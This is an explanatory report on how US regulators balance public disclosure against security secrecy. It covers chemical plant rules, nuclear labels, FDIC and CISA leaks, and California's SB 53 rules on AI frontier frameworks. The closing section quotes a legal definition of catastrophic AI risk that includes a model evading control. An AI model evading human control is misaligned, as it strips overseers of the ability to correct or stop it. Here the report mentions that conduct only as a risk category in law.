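Congress had never made CFATS permanent. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew it for two years, but Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked quick passage in the Senate (Axios, 2023), and the programme's authority expired on July 28. Paul argued that the rules favoured big companies that could afford compliance officers and duplicated other agencies' work, according to Chemistry World's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards’ expiry means rules will not be enforced*. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reports that he also predicted "nobody will notice" when the programme ended.

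In interviews for GAO's 2026 report, three trade associations and six companies said the end of terrorist vetting was their most serious loss. The government had been checking about 500,000 workers and visitors against its terrorist watchlist, which private firms cannot consult. Over the life of the programme, it found 13 people who were on the list. Supporters can point out that one such person with access to the wrong tank could do enormous harm, and Paul could answer that 13 is very few. GAO recommended that CISA offer voluntary vetting, but DHS refused, citing legal, privacy and cost problems.

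The effect on security at the plants is less clear. CISA can no longer require a plant to report its chemicals, keep to its plan or let inspectors in, and by June 2026 it had not assessed the effects of the lapse. Its chemical security staff also fell from 214 in September 2024 to 52 a year later. Residents cannot find out whether their local plant has kept its guards and alarms. They could not see the plan before 2023 either, but they could at least assume that an official had read it and could enforce it. Where a regime publishes no version of the plans, the public has only that assumption to rely on, and residents could no longer make it once CISA lost its powers.

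### What happened to the CVI already on file

CISA accepts in its 2024 notice that the lapse made the CFATS regulations inactive, including the parts that protect information. But it still treats everything it received before July 28, 2023 as CVI, and people who ask for old records must still meet the old conditions for access.

CISA now relies on a different law for its authority, which requires it to protect material it receives from unauthorised disclosure and to use it only for official duties. This is a reasonable basis for CISA to keep its own files closed, but it is much less clear what binds people outside the agency. A former contractor may still have a copy of a plant's plan, and the fines for leaking CVI are in the inactive rules. Some of these people signed non-disclosure agreements, which may still bind them. Keeping the files closed also requires good computer security, and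 in January 2024 an intruder reached the system that held CFATS data.

CFATS does not cover anything a plant has written about its security since the lapse. The plant does not have to send it to anyone, so there is no government copy for the public to request. The inactive rules would not stop the owner from publishing it.

As of autumn 2026, Congress had not revived the programme. Paul was still the main obstacle in January 2024, according to ICIS's *No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program* (2024), and CBRNE Central's *Chemical Plant Security Program Remains Lapsed Three Years After Single Senate Objection* attributes the continued lapse largely to him. He now chairs the Senate's homeland security committee and has also held up the long-term renewal of a law on sharing information about cyber threats, as Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through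 December* (2026) reports. The programme passed the House almost unanimously, but it seems unlikely to return while he holds that post.

### Graded access under the Risk Management Program

The EPA took a different approach with its Risk Management Program, which covers nearly 12,000 facilities that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals. Each facility must file a plan that describes its chemicals, its accidents over the past five years, how it prevents accidents and how it would respond to one.

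The plan must also estimate how far an accident could reach. For the worst case, the facility assumes that its largest container fails in weather that lets the chemical travel far. If the chemical is a toxic gas, it assumes that everything escapes within ten minutes. It then works out how far the cloud would travel before it stopped being dangerous, and counts the people who live within that distance of the site. The facility also describes at least one less extreme but more likely accident.

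The EPA's 1996 rules made these plans public, and the agency intended to put them online. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that anyone could then sort American plants by the number of people an attack might kill. In 1999 Congress restricted access to the accident estimates, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026), but left the rest of each plan open.

The 1999 law also required the government to study the risks and benefits of disclosure before it wrote permanent rules. In 2000 the Justice Department concluded that posting the estimates online would increase the risk of an attack, because a searchable national database would make it much easier to choose a target. The EPA concluded that disclosure would probably push companies to reduce their hazards, basing this partly on an earlier law that required companies to publish their toxic emissions. That August the two agencies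 issued a joint rule that opened the estimates to the public, but only in small quantities.

| What | Who can see it | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals, accident history, prevention and emergency measures | Anyone | Sometimes online; otherwise on request or in a federal reading room |
| Worst-case and other accident estimates | Anyone who shows photo identification at a federal reading room | On paper only; visitors may take notes but not copies |
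| Estimates for plants near the reader's home or work | The same visitors | No monthly limit |
| Estimates for plants elsewhere | The same visitors | Ten plants a month |
| Whether a given address could be within reach of an accident | Anyone who asks the EPA | Yes or no, without details |
| All the estimates for their area | State and local officials, for official use | Penalties for unauthorised disclosure |

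The rule required at least 50 reading rooms across the country. The 1999 law also made most facilities hold a public meeting to explain what their estimates meant for the people nearby, but small businesses could post a notice instead.

This design relies on neighbours and attackers wanting different amounts of the same information. A family wants to know about one or two plants, and can read about them without a monthly limit. Someone comparing targets would need hundreds of estimates, which would take years to collect at ten a month. No other regime described so far separates the two groups as neatly without denying neighbours any fact about the plant next door.

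However, the limits also hinder residents and researchers. A family may live hours from the nearest reading room, and someone who cannot take an afternoon off work may never see the estimate. Researchers who want to find out which companies have the most dangerous sites face the same limit as an attacker. The protection is also partial, because the open part of the plan lists the chemical and its quantity, and the EPA offers free software for calculating how far a cloud would spread. A patient attacker could reconstruct many of the estimates at home, so the rule mainly keeps him from getting a ready-made list.

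There is little firm evidence on whether this disclosure made plants safer. The EPA's conclusion in 2000 was a forecast based on another programme. The 1996 rules introduced accident-prevention duties together with the public plans, so a later fall in accidents could be due to either. The CFATS experience also shows that companies respond to pressures other than publicity. More than 2,700 plants reduced their chemicals or changed how they held them under that programme, which disclosed nothing to the public.

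### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The unrestricted parts of the plans have been harder to see than Congress intended in the 1999 law. The EPA took its online database down after the attacks of September 2001, and for years most people had to request a plan or visit a reading room. In 2024 the agency launched a public tool for searching the unrestricted parts, and in the spring of 2025, under the Trump administration, it took that down too. Those parts were still legally open, but people again had to file a request or travel to see them.

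Companies' duty to inform their neighbours has changed even more often. The EPA added new duties in January 2017, withdrew many of them in December 2019, and restored many in March 2024. The 2024 version entitles people who live, work or spend significant time within six miles of a facility to ask it directly for information about its chemicals, accidents and emergency plans. Companies have until May 10, 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* (2026).

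The facilities may never have to comply in full. On February 24, 2026, the EPA proposed changing several of the duties subject to that deadline, and it expected to finish the new rule late that year. Until the facilities' own duty takes effect, neighbours who want to know more than a company chooses to tell them must rely on the EPA's request process, the reading rooms and the local planning committee.

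## Has a security label been used to hide something else?

Outsiders cannot tell whether a redacted passage describes a security measure or a mistake, and the people who can tell are often the ones who redacted it. The chemical security programme's problems stayed hidden for years, although nobody seems to have applied the security label in order to hide them. It is more serious when a firm or an agency deliberately uses a label to hide something other than a security risk. In one American case a chief executive at least partly admitted to doing this, and in two others critics accused the NRC of it on weaker evidence.

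### Bayer's plant in West Virginia

On the night of August 28, 2008, an explosion at Bayer CropScience's pesticide plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers and threw a 2.5-ton steel vessel across the site. About 80 feet from the blast, but not in the vessel's path, stood a tank that could hold nearly 40,000 pounds of methyl isocyanate (MIC), the chemical that killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. These details come from an April 2009 hearing, recorded in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Secrecy in the Response to Bayer's Chemical Plant Explosion* (2012).

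The company told the emergency services very little that night. A staff member reported being "only allowed" to tell the 911 dispatcher there was an emergency. Bayer would not confirm which chemicals were involved for nearly three hours, and officials had to tell about 40,000 residents to take shelter without that information. Bayer's chief executive, William Buckner, gave Congress a different account of the evening, but Chemical Facility Security News (2009), a specialist blog, found that the 911 transcripts supported the local witnesses.

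Bayer invoked a security label later, when the US Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that finds the causes of chemical accidents and reports them to the public, began to investigate. The label, Sensitive Security Information (SSI), covers unclassified details that could endanger transport if they became public, such as an airport's screening procedures. It could apply to a pesticide factory because the plant, on the Kanawha River, came under a 2002 law on port and waterfront security. The Coast Guard enforces that law and decides disputes over the label.

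No company had tried this in a Board investigation before. In January 2009 some of Bayer's managers considered using the label to deny the Board documents about MIC. Company lawyers said to apply it liberally and to strike out any reference to equipment, piping or documents involving MIC or chlorine. Staff marked thousands of pages. The Board and the Coast Guard at first had to take the claims at face value, partly because neither knew how the rules applied to a chemical plant. The Board postponed a public meeting planned for March 19 after Bayer's lawyers demanded secrecy, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *CSB Reschedules W.VA. Meeting After Bayer Secrecy Demands* (2009).

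The motive came out because Congress could demand the company's own papers, and House investigators obtained the lawyers' instructions. In his written testimony for the April 21 hearing, Buckner conceded that "some business reasons" had "also motivated our desire for confidentiality", according to Ward (2009), a reporter who followed the case for the Charleston Gazette. Bayer wanted to limit bad publicity and avoid public pressure to store less MIC by changing its technology, or to stop making the chemical altogether. The plant was then the only site in the United States that still made and stored large amounts of MIC.

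Few cases of this kind have such good evidence, since Buckner was speaking against his company's interest and the instructions to the lawyers' staff fit what he said. But he said "also," so he was not claiming that security had been a pretext throughout. A tank of MIC is an obvious target, and a diagram of the pipes leading to it could help a saboteur. Bayer had a legitimate reason to protect some pages, but it used the same label on many others.

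After reviewing its material with the Coast Guard, the Board presented its preliminary findings in Institute on April 23. It blamed the explosion on a runaway chemical reaction and reported significant lapses in safety management and outdated operating procedures, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *In Preliminary Findings, CSB Investigators Report Bayer CropScience Explosion* (2009). In May the chairmen of the relevant House and Senate committees asked the Board to investigate more deeply. Bayer said in August 2009 that it would cut its stock of MIC by 80 percent, and in 2011 it stopped making MIC there. Other pressures, including a lawsuit by residents, contributed to these decisions, but this was roughly the public reaction that Bayer had hoped to avoid.

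### The study of spent nuclear fuel

Used reactor fuel gives off so much heat that operators keep it in pools of water for about five years. After the attacks of September 2001, a group of scientists published a paper arguing that an enemy could drain a pool and start a fire with worse consequences than Chernobyl. Congress ordered a study of the risk, which the NRC paid for and the National Academies carried out. The Academies are private scientific bodies with a federal charter to advise the government, and their panel delivered a classified report in July 2004.

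Congress also wanted an unclassified summary "as soon as practicable". NRC staff took this to mean about January 2005, according to Dean's (2005) internal note, *NAS Spent Fuel Study Milestones*. The Academies sent the NRC a draft in November 2004, and the two disagreed over it for months. The public version appeared on April 6, 2005.

#### The argument from aggregation

The draft contained no secret facts, and the NRC did not claim that it did. An NRC official told the New York Times that the problem was "aggregation", meaning that a reader could put harmless pieces of information together and learn something useful for an attack (Wald, 2005, *Agencies Fight Over Report on Sensitive Atomic Wastes*).

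Information that is harmless on its own can be dangerous when combined with other information. The monthly limit on reading chemical accident estimates rests on this idea, and courts have accepted it too, often under the name "mosaic". An NRC task force set up during the dispute collected the rulings in *Task Force Report on Public Disclosure of Security-Related Information*, which Cyr and Reyes (2005) sent to the agency's commissioners. In one case, a court let the customs service withhold data on cargo inspections at a seaport because somebody could combine them with other known data to get around the inspections.

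The argument is very hard to answer. If an official objects to a sentence, the author can defend it or cut it. If the official objects to the combination, cutting any one sentence will not settle the matter. The presidential order on classified information therefore set a stricter test. Officials could classify a compilation of unclassified facts only if it revealed an additional connection that met the standard for secrecy and that the separate facts did not already reveal. An official who applies this test properly has to be able to say what additional secret the compilation reveals.

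The task force also noted that the argument does not normally work for information that is readily available to the public, since withholding it would protect nothing. By that standard, the NRC had a weak case for hiding the general danger of a pool fire, which the scientists' paper had already described, but a better case for protecting the panel's technical detail about particular kinds of attack.

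#### A rebuttal of a report that nobody could read

In March 2005 the Academies took the unusual step of sending members of Congress their own version, with the classified material removed but some sensitive unclassified information left in. A few days later, on March 14, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2005) sent Congress a public letter and report criticising the classified study. Its chairman, Nils Diaz, wrote that the panel had "identified some scenarios that are unreasonable" and that some of its recommendations had no sound technical basis. He cited, for example, a finding that it would be prudent to move fuel earlier from the pools into dry casks, which are sealed steel and concrete containers.

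The public could read the criticism but not the study. The Academies' executive officer, William Colglazier, told Wald that the NRC had given an "incomplete and, consequently, less than accurate description" of the classified study. Three scientists who had written or reviewed it agreed, but they could not say what the NRC had gotten wrong because the study was still secret.

Dean's note suggests that the NRC sent its letter when it did because of a deadline, although the timing looked like an attempt to get its side out first. Congress had asked the NRC to respond to the study within 90 days of its annual funding law, which made the response due on March 8, and the letter was six days late. Colglazier did have a point about how the NRC chose to describe the study. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the public version concluded only that the NRC, after analysing each plant, might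 find earlier moves to dry casks prudent at some of them. Frank von Hippel, a Princeton physicist who had reviewed the study and wanted it to go much further on dry storage, told Wald that he found the NRC's account "peculiar". The wording in the classified report may have differed a little, but his comment is good evidence that the study did not urge a general move to dry casks, because he had seen it and thought it too timid.

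#### What the published version kept

The public version contained every finding and recommendation, some "slightly reworded", according to the National Research Council's *Safety and Security of Commercial Spent Nuclear Fuel Storage* (2006). The panel removed details that might help terrorists exploit a weakness. In a letter to Representative Edward Markey, Diaz (2005) wrote that the public version held "the vast majority" of what the Academies had sent for review. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had therefore secured fairly small changes after months of argument.

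Readers learned that an attack that drained a pool could, under some conditions, cause a fire and a large release of radiation. They also learned that the panel wanted operators to rearrange the fuel to spread out the hottest parts, which it thought all plants could probably do quickly and cheaply, and to install water sprays that would still work in a damaged building.

The panel concluded that limits on sharing information were slowing work on the pools' weaknesses. Plant operators, their contractors and some of the NRC's own staff had complained of this. The panel itself had sometimes failed to get information it needed, including information on the design basis threat. Members of the public had also complained, and NRC staff had told them they had no "need to know". The panel thought the NRC could safely tell the public about the general kinds of threat it was considering and the general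 steps it was taking.

The delay probably harmed the public more than the plants. The NRC had the classified report from July 2004, and by February 2005 it was giving operators specific recommendations on protecting their pools, but residents and local officials knew much less about the risk or the remedies until April.

#### Was the NRC protecting the industry?

Some critics thought so. In March 2005, the Nuclear Security Coalition, an alliance of 47 campaign groups, accused the NRC of stalling the report to protect the nuclear industry (NC WARN, *Coalition Decries Withholding of Report Damaging to Nuclear Industry*, 2005). Markey called the NRC's objections "unreasonable" and asked its Inspector General, the agency's internal watchdog, to investigate whether it had improperly kept information from Congress and the public (Edward Markey's office, 2005).

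Neither accusation came with evidence of motive comparable to Buckner's testimony. The published text also counts against a cover-up, because it kept the finding about the NRC's own secrecy, which an agency trying to avoid embarrassment would have fought hardest to remove. The NRC was unusually nervous at the time. In October 2004, a few weeks before the draft arrived, it had taken its online document library down for the second time since 2001 to remove sensitive files. The simplest explanation is that the two sides honestly disagreed about how much could safely be published, and nobody had the authority to decide between them.

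The task force came close to saying this. The grant that paid for the study had a standard publication clause that nobody had adapted to a report on terrorism. The task force recommended that future agreements say clearly who marks sensitive material and who approves the public text, and suggested adding a way to settle disputes, such as mediation by the Justice Department. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Voting Record* (2005) shows that all five commissioners approved the recommendations in June 2005. Several wanted the task force's report made public.

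### The dam above the Oconee plant

The Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina lies downstream of the Jocassee Dam. In July 2011, four months after a tsunami flooded the Fukushima plant in Japan, NRC engineers finished a report on what could happen to American reactors if upstream dams failed. The NRC published it in March 2012 with passages blacked out as sensitive security-related information.

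Richard Perkins, the report's lead author, wrote to the NRC's Inspector General in September 2012. He alleged that the agency had deliberately mislabelled safety information as security information to hide it. He said publishing the redacted passages would have embarrassed the NRC because they showed it had long known about a serious flood risk and had failed to act on it properly. Lawrence Criscione, another NRC engineer, raised similar concerns about Oconee with the agency's chairman that month. The Huffington Post reported Perkins's complaint, and in October it described an unredacted copy of the report.

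The NRC said in its defence that details of how a dam failure would affect a reactor could be useful to an attacker, and that it had consulted other federal agencies about what to remove. The consultation makes a private motive less likely, since the other agencies would have had to share that motive or fail to notice it. But those agencies would have been judging the danger of releasing facts about dams, and had less reason to ask whether a passage embarrassed the NRC.

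Unlike most critics, Perkins knew what the blacked-out text contained. He was well placed to judge whether the passages dealt with safety or security, but less well placed to judge why other people had removed them. His complaint does not appear to have led to a published finding on motive. In March 2012, as part of its response to Fukushima, the NRC told every American plant to reassess its flood hazards, so it was not avoiding the subject of floods in general. It might still have wanted to hide how long it had known about the flood risk at Oconee.

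### Would the hidden text have helped an attacker?

Motive is hard for outsiders to establish, so a useful first step is to ask whether the withheld text would have helped someone plan an attack.

| | Bayer | Spent fuel | Oconee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Sensitive Security Information | Classified at first; later Safeguards Information and other sensitive categories | Sensitive security-related information |
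| Who applied it | The company | The NRC | The NRC |
| Useful to an attacker | Diagrams of tanks and pipes | Technical details of possible attacks | Possibly the flood estimates |
| Little or no use to an attacker | Causes of the accident; the debate over storing MIC | Most findings and recommendations | The history of what the NRC knew and when |
| Motive | Business reasons, admitted in part | Protecting industry, alleged by campaigners; honest disagreement more likely | Avoiding embarrassment, alleged by the lead author |

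Each label covered some text that deserved protection and some that did not. At Bayer, the best evidence that some did not is that the Coast Guard, the agency responsible for the label, helped prepare the April meeting and so had a chance to object before the Board explained the accident in public. The presence of MIC was hardly a secret either, since Representative Henry Waxman had held a hearing in West Virginia about the same plant in December 1984, days after the Bhopal disaster.

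The NRC had a precedent for its position on Oconee. In 2003 a federal court in Utah let the government withhold maps of the flooding that would follow a breach of the Hoover or Glen Canyon dams, because they could help terrorists judge how much damage an attack would do. An estimate of how deep the water would be at a reactor is similar information. But if the NRC believed that somebody might attack the dam upstream of Oconee, it also had a strong reason to improve the plant's flood protection quickly. The precedent also does not cover the dates of the NRC's letters and its decisions to wait, which would be of almost no use to an attacker.

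Only a line-by-line review can reliably separate a flood estimate from an account of who ignored it. In 2005, NRC staff had to review a document this way when someone requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, and release whatever they could separate. When deciding what to put in the agency's online library, staff generally withheld the whole document if they found something sensitive in it.

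### What the law forbids

Congress responded to the Bayer case within six months of the hearing. In October 2009 it passed the American Communities' Right to Public Information Act as one section of the Department of Homeland Security's annual funding law. Under the Act, nobody may use the SSI label:

- to conceal a violation of law, inefficiency or administrative error
- to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency
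- to restrain competition
- to prevent or delay the release of information that does not need protection for the sake of transport security

Buckner's stated reasons fit fairly clearly under the second and fourth items. Presidential orders on classified information had long contained a list in nearly the same words. The order in force during the spent-fuel dispute had one, and so does the order that replaced it in December 2009. Federal rules on the broader category of controlled unclassified information also forbid agencies to use a marking to hide illegality, negligence or embarrassing facts.

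The law on nuclear Safeguards Information, by contrast, has no list of forbidden purposes. It relies on a test of harm and a requirement to apply the minimum restrictions. A judge can apply a test of harm by reading the labelled passage. Applying a ban on bad motives means finding out why an official or a lawyer chose the label, which usually takes internal papers or a witness. Congress had both in the Bayer case, while Perkins had only the text he had written and his own view of his superiors.

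The 2009 Act also sets no penalty for applying a dishonest label, although it removes the legal basis for one. A company could mark thousands of pages, lose the argument over most of them months later, and face no penalty for the delay. Mixed motives are another difficulty. If Bayer had marked only the diagram of the MIC pipes, the label would have been justified, even if the managers who chose it were also worried about press coverage.

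Outsiders can use freedom of information law to challenge a label without proving motive, and the law has become stricter on agencies in some respects. In 2005 the NRC's task force relied partly on an exemption for internal agency records. Many courts then held that an agency using this exemption did not have to weigh the public interest if it showed that disclosure could help somebody evade the law. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* in 2011. Since 2016 agencies must also be able to foresee actual harm from releasing a record before they withhold it. The 2016 rule does not apply where another statute forbids release, so it does little to help people requesting SSI or Safeguards Information.

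Employees who see a label misused have some protection. Officials with access to classified information may formally challenge a classification, and the presidential order tells agencies not to punish them for it. The important case for SSI is *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean*. Robert MacLean, a federal air marshal, told a reporter in 2003 that the government was cancelling overnight missions to save money, shortly after it had warned of a hijacking plot. The government later decided that the message he had revealed was SSI and dismissed him. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that he could claim protection under the whistleblower law, because only a regulation, and no statute, specifically prohibited the disclosure.

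Some safeguards apply whatever the motive for secrecy. The Department of Homeland Security's 2007 funding law made SSI more than three years old open to release on request, unless it is part of a current security plan or the Secretary gives a written reason for keeping it secret. It also lets parties to federal civil lawsuits seek access if they show a substantial need and pass a background check. The CFATS rules gave plaintiffs no such right, and Safeguards Information has no fixed expiry date.

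## Did the protected documents stay protected?

The protected documents did not always stay protected. In September 2015 an FDIC employee left with parts of four large financial firms' living wills, though the FDIC reported no evidence that the stolen material had spread further. In January 2024 an intruder broke into the online system that held chemical plants' security plans, but CISA found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. For nuclear plants, the public record is too limited to show how often Safeguards Information (SGI) has leaked.

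### The theft at the FDIC

Allison Aytes was a senior employee in the FDIC office that handles the largest firms' living wills. In August 2015 she used her work computer to apply for jobs at firms that had filed them, according to *Former Senior Employee at FDIC Convicted of Embezzling Confidential Documents* (2018), an announcement by the agency's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General. On August 27, a day after someone contacted her about a possible job at one of the banks, she printed information from that bank's living will. She resigned on September 16, and on her last day she copied parts of three firms' living wills onto an unencrypted USB drive.

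FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Controls for Mitigating the Risk of an Unauthorized Release* (2016) explains that she took the confidential summary and strategy description for each firm, but not the supporting appendices. Investigators recovered the drive and found that she also had a paper copy of a fourth firm's summary. She had interviewed with two of the four firms after resigning. In December 2018 a federal jury in Brooklyn convicted her on two counts of stealing government property, for which she faced up to 20 years in prison.

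A bank might learn a great deal from a stolen copy of a rival's plan, and a job applicant who had read a bank's confidential plan could prepare unusually well for an interview there. Investigators did not report that Aytes had shown the documents to anyone. Recovering the drive limited the damage, but somebody could have read or copied the files first.

### Why the controls did not stop her

The OIG identified seven controls that should have reduced the risk, and found that the FDIC had applied six of them to Aytes. For example, she had undergone a background investigation, completed security training, and certified on leaving that she was taking nothing confidential. The seventh was a block on copying files to removable drives. The FDIC had put her account under the block in November 2013, but a flaw in the software on her computer may have let her copy the files anyway, and the agency had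 no procedure for testing the block. It was the only one of the seven controls that could have stopped her without depending on her honesty or somebody else's judgement.

The office that gave Aytes access to the plans didn't know that her background investigation had found major financial problems. For privacy reasons, the FDIC's personnel staff normally passed on only the overall result of an investigation. In 2015 she broke security policy by sending sensitive information to her personal email accounts. Her managers gave her a warning letter and a formal improvement plan, and suspended her for five days, but she could still open, download and print every firm's plan until the day she left.

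Officials told the OIG that restricting Aytes's access could have exposed the FDIC to a claim of unfair treatment. Limiting all staff to the plans of firms they were working on, as the FDIC began to do after the theft, would have restricted her access without singling her out. Before then, authorised staff could read any firm's plan unless they declared a conflict of interest. The FDIC therefore relied on Aytes to disclose that she was applying for jobs at the banks, and she declared no conflict.

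According to FDIC OIG, the most important gap was the lack of an insider threat programme, in which staff from the personnel, legal, security and computing offices would share such warnings. The FDIC had drafted a policy for one in 2015, but work on it stalled after the official hired to help manage these risks left in August, the month before the theft.

The OIG audited the security of the living wills in July 2014 and made seven recommendations. The FDIC acted on all seven, and the theft happened 14 months after that audit. The 2016 audit made six more recommendations, which the FDIC accepted. By then the FDIC was checking monthly who could open the plans and reviewing weekly what those people printed, but it had no written procedures for either check, so the auditors could not test whether they worked. A regulator may therefore carry out every recommendation in an audit and still have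 serious gaps in its security.

### What the FDIC told Congress

Federal agencies must notify Congress of a "major" information security incident within seven days. The White House budget office defined the term on October 30, 2015, a month after the FDIC discovered the theft. FDIC OIG's *The FDIC's Response, Reporting, and Interactions with Congress Concerning Information Security Incidents* (2018) reports that FDIC officials met three times in early November to discuss what they had to report. They decided to mention the theft in the agency's annual security report, which reached Congress in March 2016.

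The annual report said only that a departing employee had taken "sensitive business information regarding a limited number of large financial institutions". It did not mention living wills, and it omitted an earlier draft's statement that the information was on a flash drive. The FDIC also told Congress in the report that none of the year's incidents had required immediate notification. The OIG concluded that the FDIC had not conveyed how serious the theft was.

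The FDIC's chairman at the time, Martin Gruenberg, told the OIG that the annual report was the "natural vehicle" because it was due so soon after the incident. This reasonably explains the timing, since the definition of a major incident was new, but it does not explain the wording. The FDIC could have told Congress that an employee had stolen parts of several living wills, and that investigators had recovered them, without revealing anything about a bank's finances or strategy. It also wasn't keeping the news from the four firms, which it had already told in early October.

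The theft was one of eight cases between September 2015 and February 2016 in which departing employees took sensitive information. In the other seven, the information included personal details of bank customers, and the FDIC eventually counted 121,633 people affected. It told Congress that the evidence suggested these employees had copied the data "inadvertently". The OIG found that the FDIC sometimes described the incidents inaccurately and tended to play down the risks. For example, one former employee denied copying anything, and the FDIC got the drive back from her lawyer more than 11 weeks after she first downloaded the information.

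### The intrusion into the chemical security system

From January 23 to 26, 2024, an intruder had access to part of CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the online system through which chemical facilities had sent in their CFATS filings. The programme's authority had lapsed six months earlier, but CISA still held 16 years of submissions. CISA (2024) told the facilities that the intruder could potentially have seen:

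- the Top-Screen questionnaires, including details of how each site stored its chemicals
- assessments of each site's weaknesses
- site security plans
- personal details of workers and visitors whom the government had checked for links to terrorism
- the names and business contact details of people with accounts on the system

CISA found no evidence that the intruder had read or taken any of this. It traced the activity to a network device connected to the system and found no sign that the intruder got past it. CISA had encrypted all the data and said that the intruder's type of access would not have reached the keys. The encryption makes the finding more convincing, because CISA was not relying only on a lack of traces. But the agency was investigating a failure of its own security, and outsiders cannot check its evidence.

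CISA noticed the intrusion on the intrusion's last day and took the system offline immediately, but it did not write to the facilities until June 20, almost five months later. According to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*, the incident counted as major because of the number of people and organisations whose data was potentially at risk, even without evidence of theft. CISA could not contact the workers and visitors directly because it had never collected their addresses. It asked the facilities to pass on the warning or supply contact details, but could not require them to do either.

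CISA offered 18 months of credit monitoring and other identity protection to the people checked between December 2015 and July 2023. There was no equivalent for plants whose security plans might have been exposed, and moving a chlorine tank or rebuilding a fence is much harder than changing a password. CISA encouraged the plants to keep up their security and deal with weaknesses as they normally would, but since the lapse it could not require them to.

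An agency can reduce this risk by deleting records it no longer needs or archiving them offline. CISA had a reason to keep some records, since Congress might have revived the programme, but it did not need to keep 16 years of filings on an internet-connected system while it had no power to enforce them.

### The nuclear record

No single theft or intrusion provides the same evidence of how well the NRC and the firms it regulates protect SGI. The best public source is the NRC's list of "escalated" enforcement actions. According to NRC's *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions*, these include the three most serious of its four grades of violation, inspection findings above Green, fines, and notices to individuals. The NRC generally records a violation of the lowest grade without issuing a formal notice, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline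 in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). Wilful violations go through the formal process whatever their grade.

The list therefore shows serious violations that the NRC caught and punished, but not how often SGI leaked. Some violations involve no leak, such as a guard leaving a patrol schedule in an unlocked cabinet where nobody reads it, and a leak that nobody notices, such as an engineer secretly copying that schedule, never appears on the list. The list would also normally omit cases where somebody made SGI public without knowing about the label, because the NRC does not usually apply its rules to them. The NRC also doesn't describe security findings at individual power plants, so a reader often cannot tell whether a finding concerned a mislaid document or a broken alarm.

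Comparisons over time are difficult too. In 2016 the NRC revised its enforcement policy and began grading information security violations by risk. Any later fall in serious violations could mean that firms had become more careful, or that the NRC had started giving the same mistake a lower grade. Only the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, commented on the revision. Morgan Lewis reports a slight overall decline in escalated actions for 2025, but that figure covers every kind of violation, so it is not evidence about SGI.

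### Insiders, intruders and central stores

Both known incidents involved a central store that held many firms' documents. A dishonest employee at one bank could steal that bank's living will, but Aytes could open every firm's. The regulators cannot avoid this risk entirely, because they need to hold all the living wills to compare them, and the FDIC would need them quickly in a crisis. They can limit how many living wills each employee may open and how long old ones stay online.

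Many chemical plants and their contractors also kept copies of protected documents. A thief at any one of them would get much less than an intruder in the central system, but CISA would have a much harder time noticing the theft.

The two incidents also call for different defences. Encryption seems to have kept the chemical filings from an outsider, but it would not have stopped Aytes from opening the plans, because she had permission to read them. The FDIC has also been attacked by an outsider, who began a long intrusion into its network in August 2011, before any of the largest banks had filed a living will. The attacker got into more than 90 computers, including some used by the former chairman, and gained access to a lot of sensitive data.

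The chemical intrusion is an argument against the NRC's proposal to let people view SGI from networked computers, though not a decisive one, because the encryption apparently held. CISA is the government's own cybersecurity agency, and if an intruder could reach the edge of its system, smaller organisations should expect the same. The NRC would also need a way to detect misuse by people who are allowed to read the files.

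### How many leaks went unnoticed?

There may have been more leaks than the ones we know about. The FDIC's monitoring software recorded Aytes's copying on the day it happened, but staff did not notice until 13 days later. Between September 2015 and February 2016 the software flagged 604,178 possible security violations, and FDIC OIG found that only one person was reviewing them. In all eight cases the FDIC discovered the copying after the employee had left, and in one it took 68 days.

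Employees who stayed were even less likely to attract attention. Staff could not analyse "the vast majority" of the alerts about removable drives, according to audit findings that American Banker reported. Before September 2015 the software did not monitor copying to these drives, so copying a living will to one would not have raised an alert. The system that stored the plans also failed to log some downloads.

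An agency that looks for leaks will usually report more of them than one that doesn't. In American Banker's *Former FDIC Risk Analyst Under Investigation for Stolen Living Will Data*, the FDIC's acting inspector general, Fred Gibson, said he did not know of any other agency with a monitoring programme like the FDIC's. The FDIC had 20 information breaches in its 2015 fiscal year, which appalled some former employees. Part of that total may reflect better detection, so an agency with no reported breaches does not necessarily protect its documents better.

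Harm is just as hard to measure. A bank that used a rival's stolen plan would want to hide it, and an attacker who had read a plant's security plan might wait years to use it. We can therefore learn little from either incident about the danger of publishing the documents, especially since investigators recovered the stolen living wills and CISA found no theft.

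## How do AI laws and company policies divide what is published from what is withheld?

The companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about catastrophic risk but withhold parts of them. Under California law and the companies' own policies, the developer writes the public version, decides what to redact and keeps the full text. European officials can read more than the public version. Some developers have also let staff at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read the withheld material, and much of what outsiders know about it comes from METR.

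### California's redaction clause

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an online archive's copy of the law, each of these large developers must publish a frontier AI framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful supervision, or a model that evades control.

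The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. With each new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarising its risk assessments and their results.

The developer may redact these documents when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or the national security of the United States, or to comply with another law. In the published version, it must describe the character of any redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must keep the unredacted text for five years.

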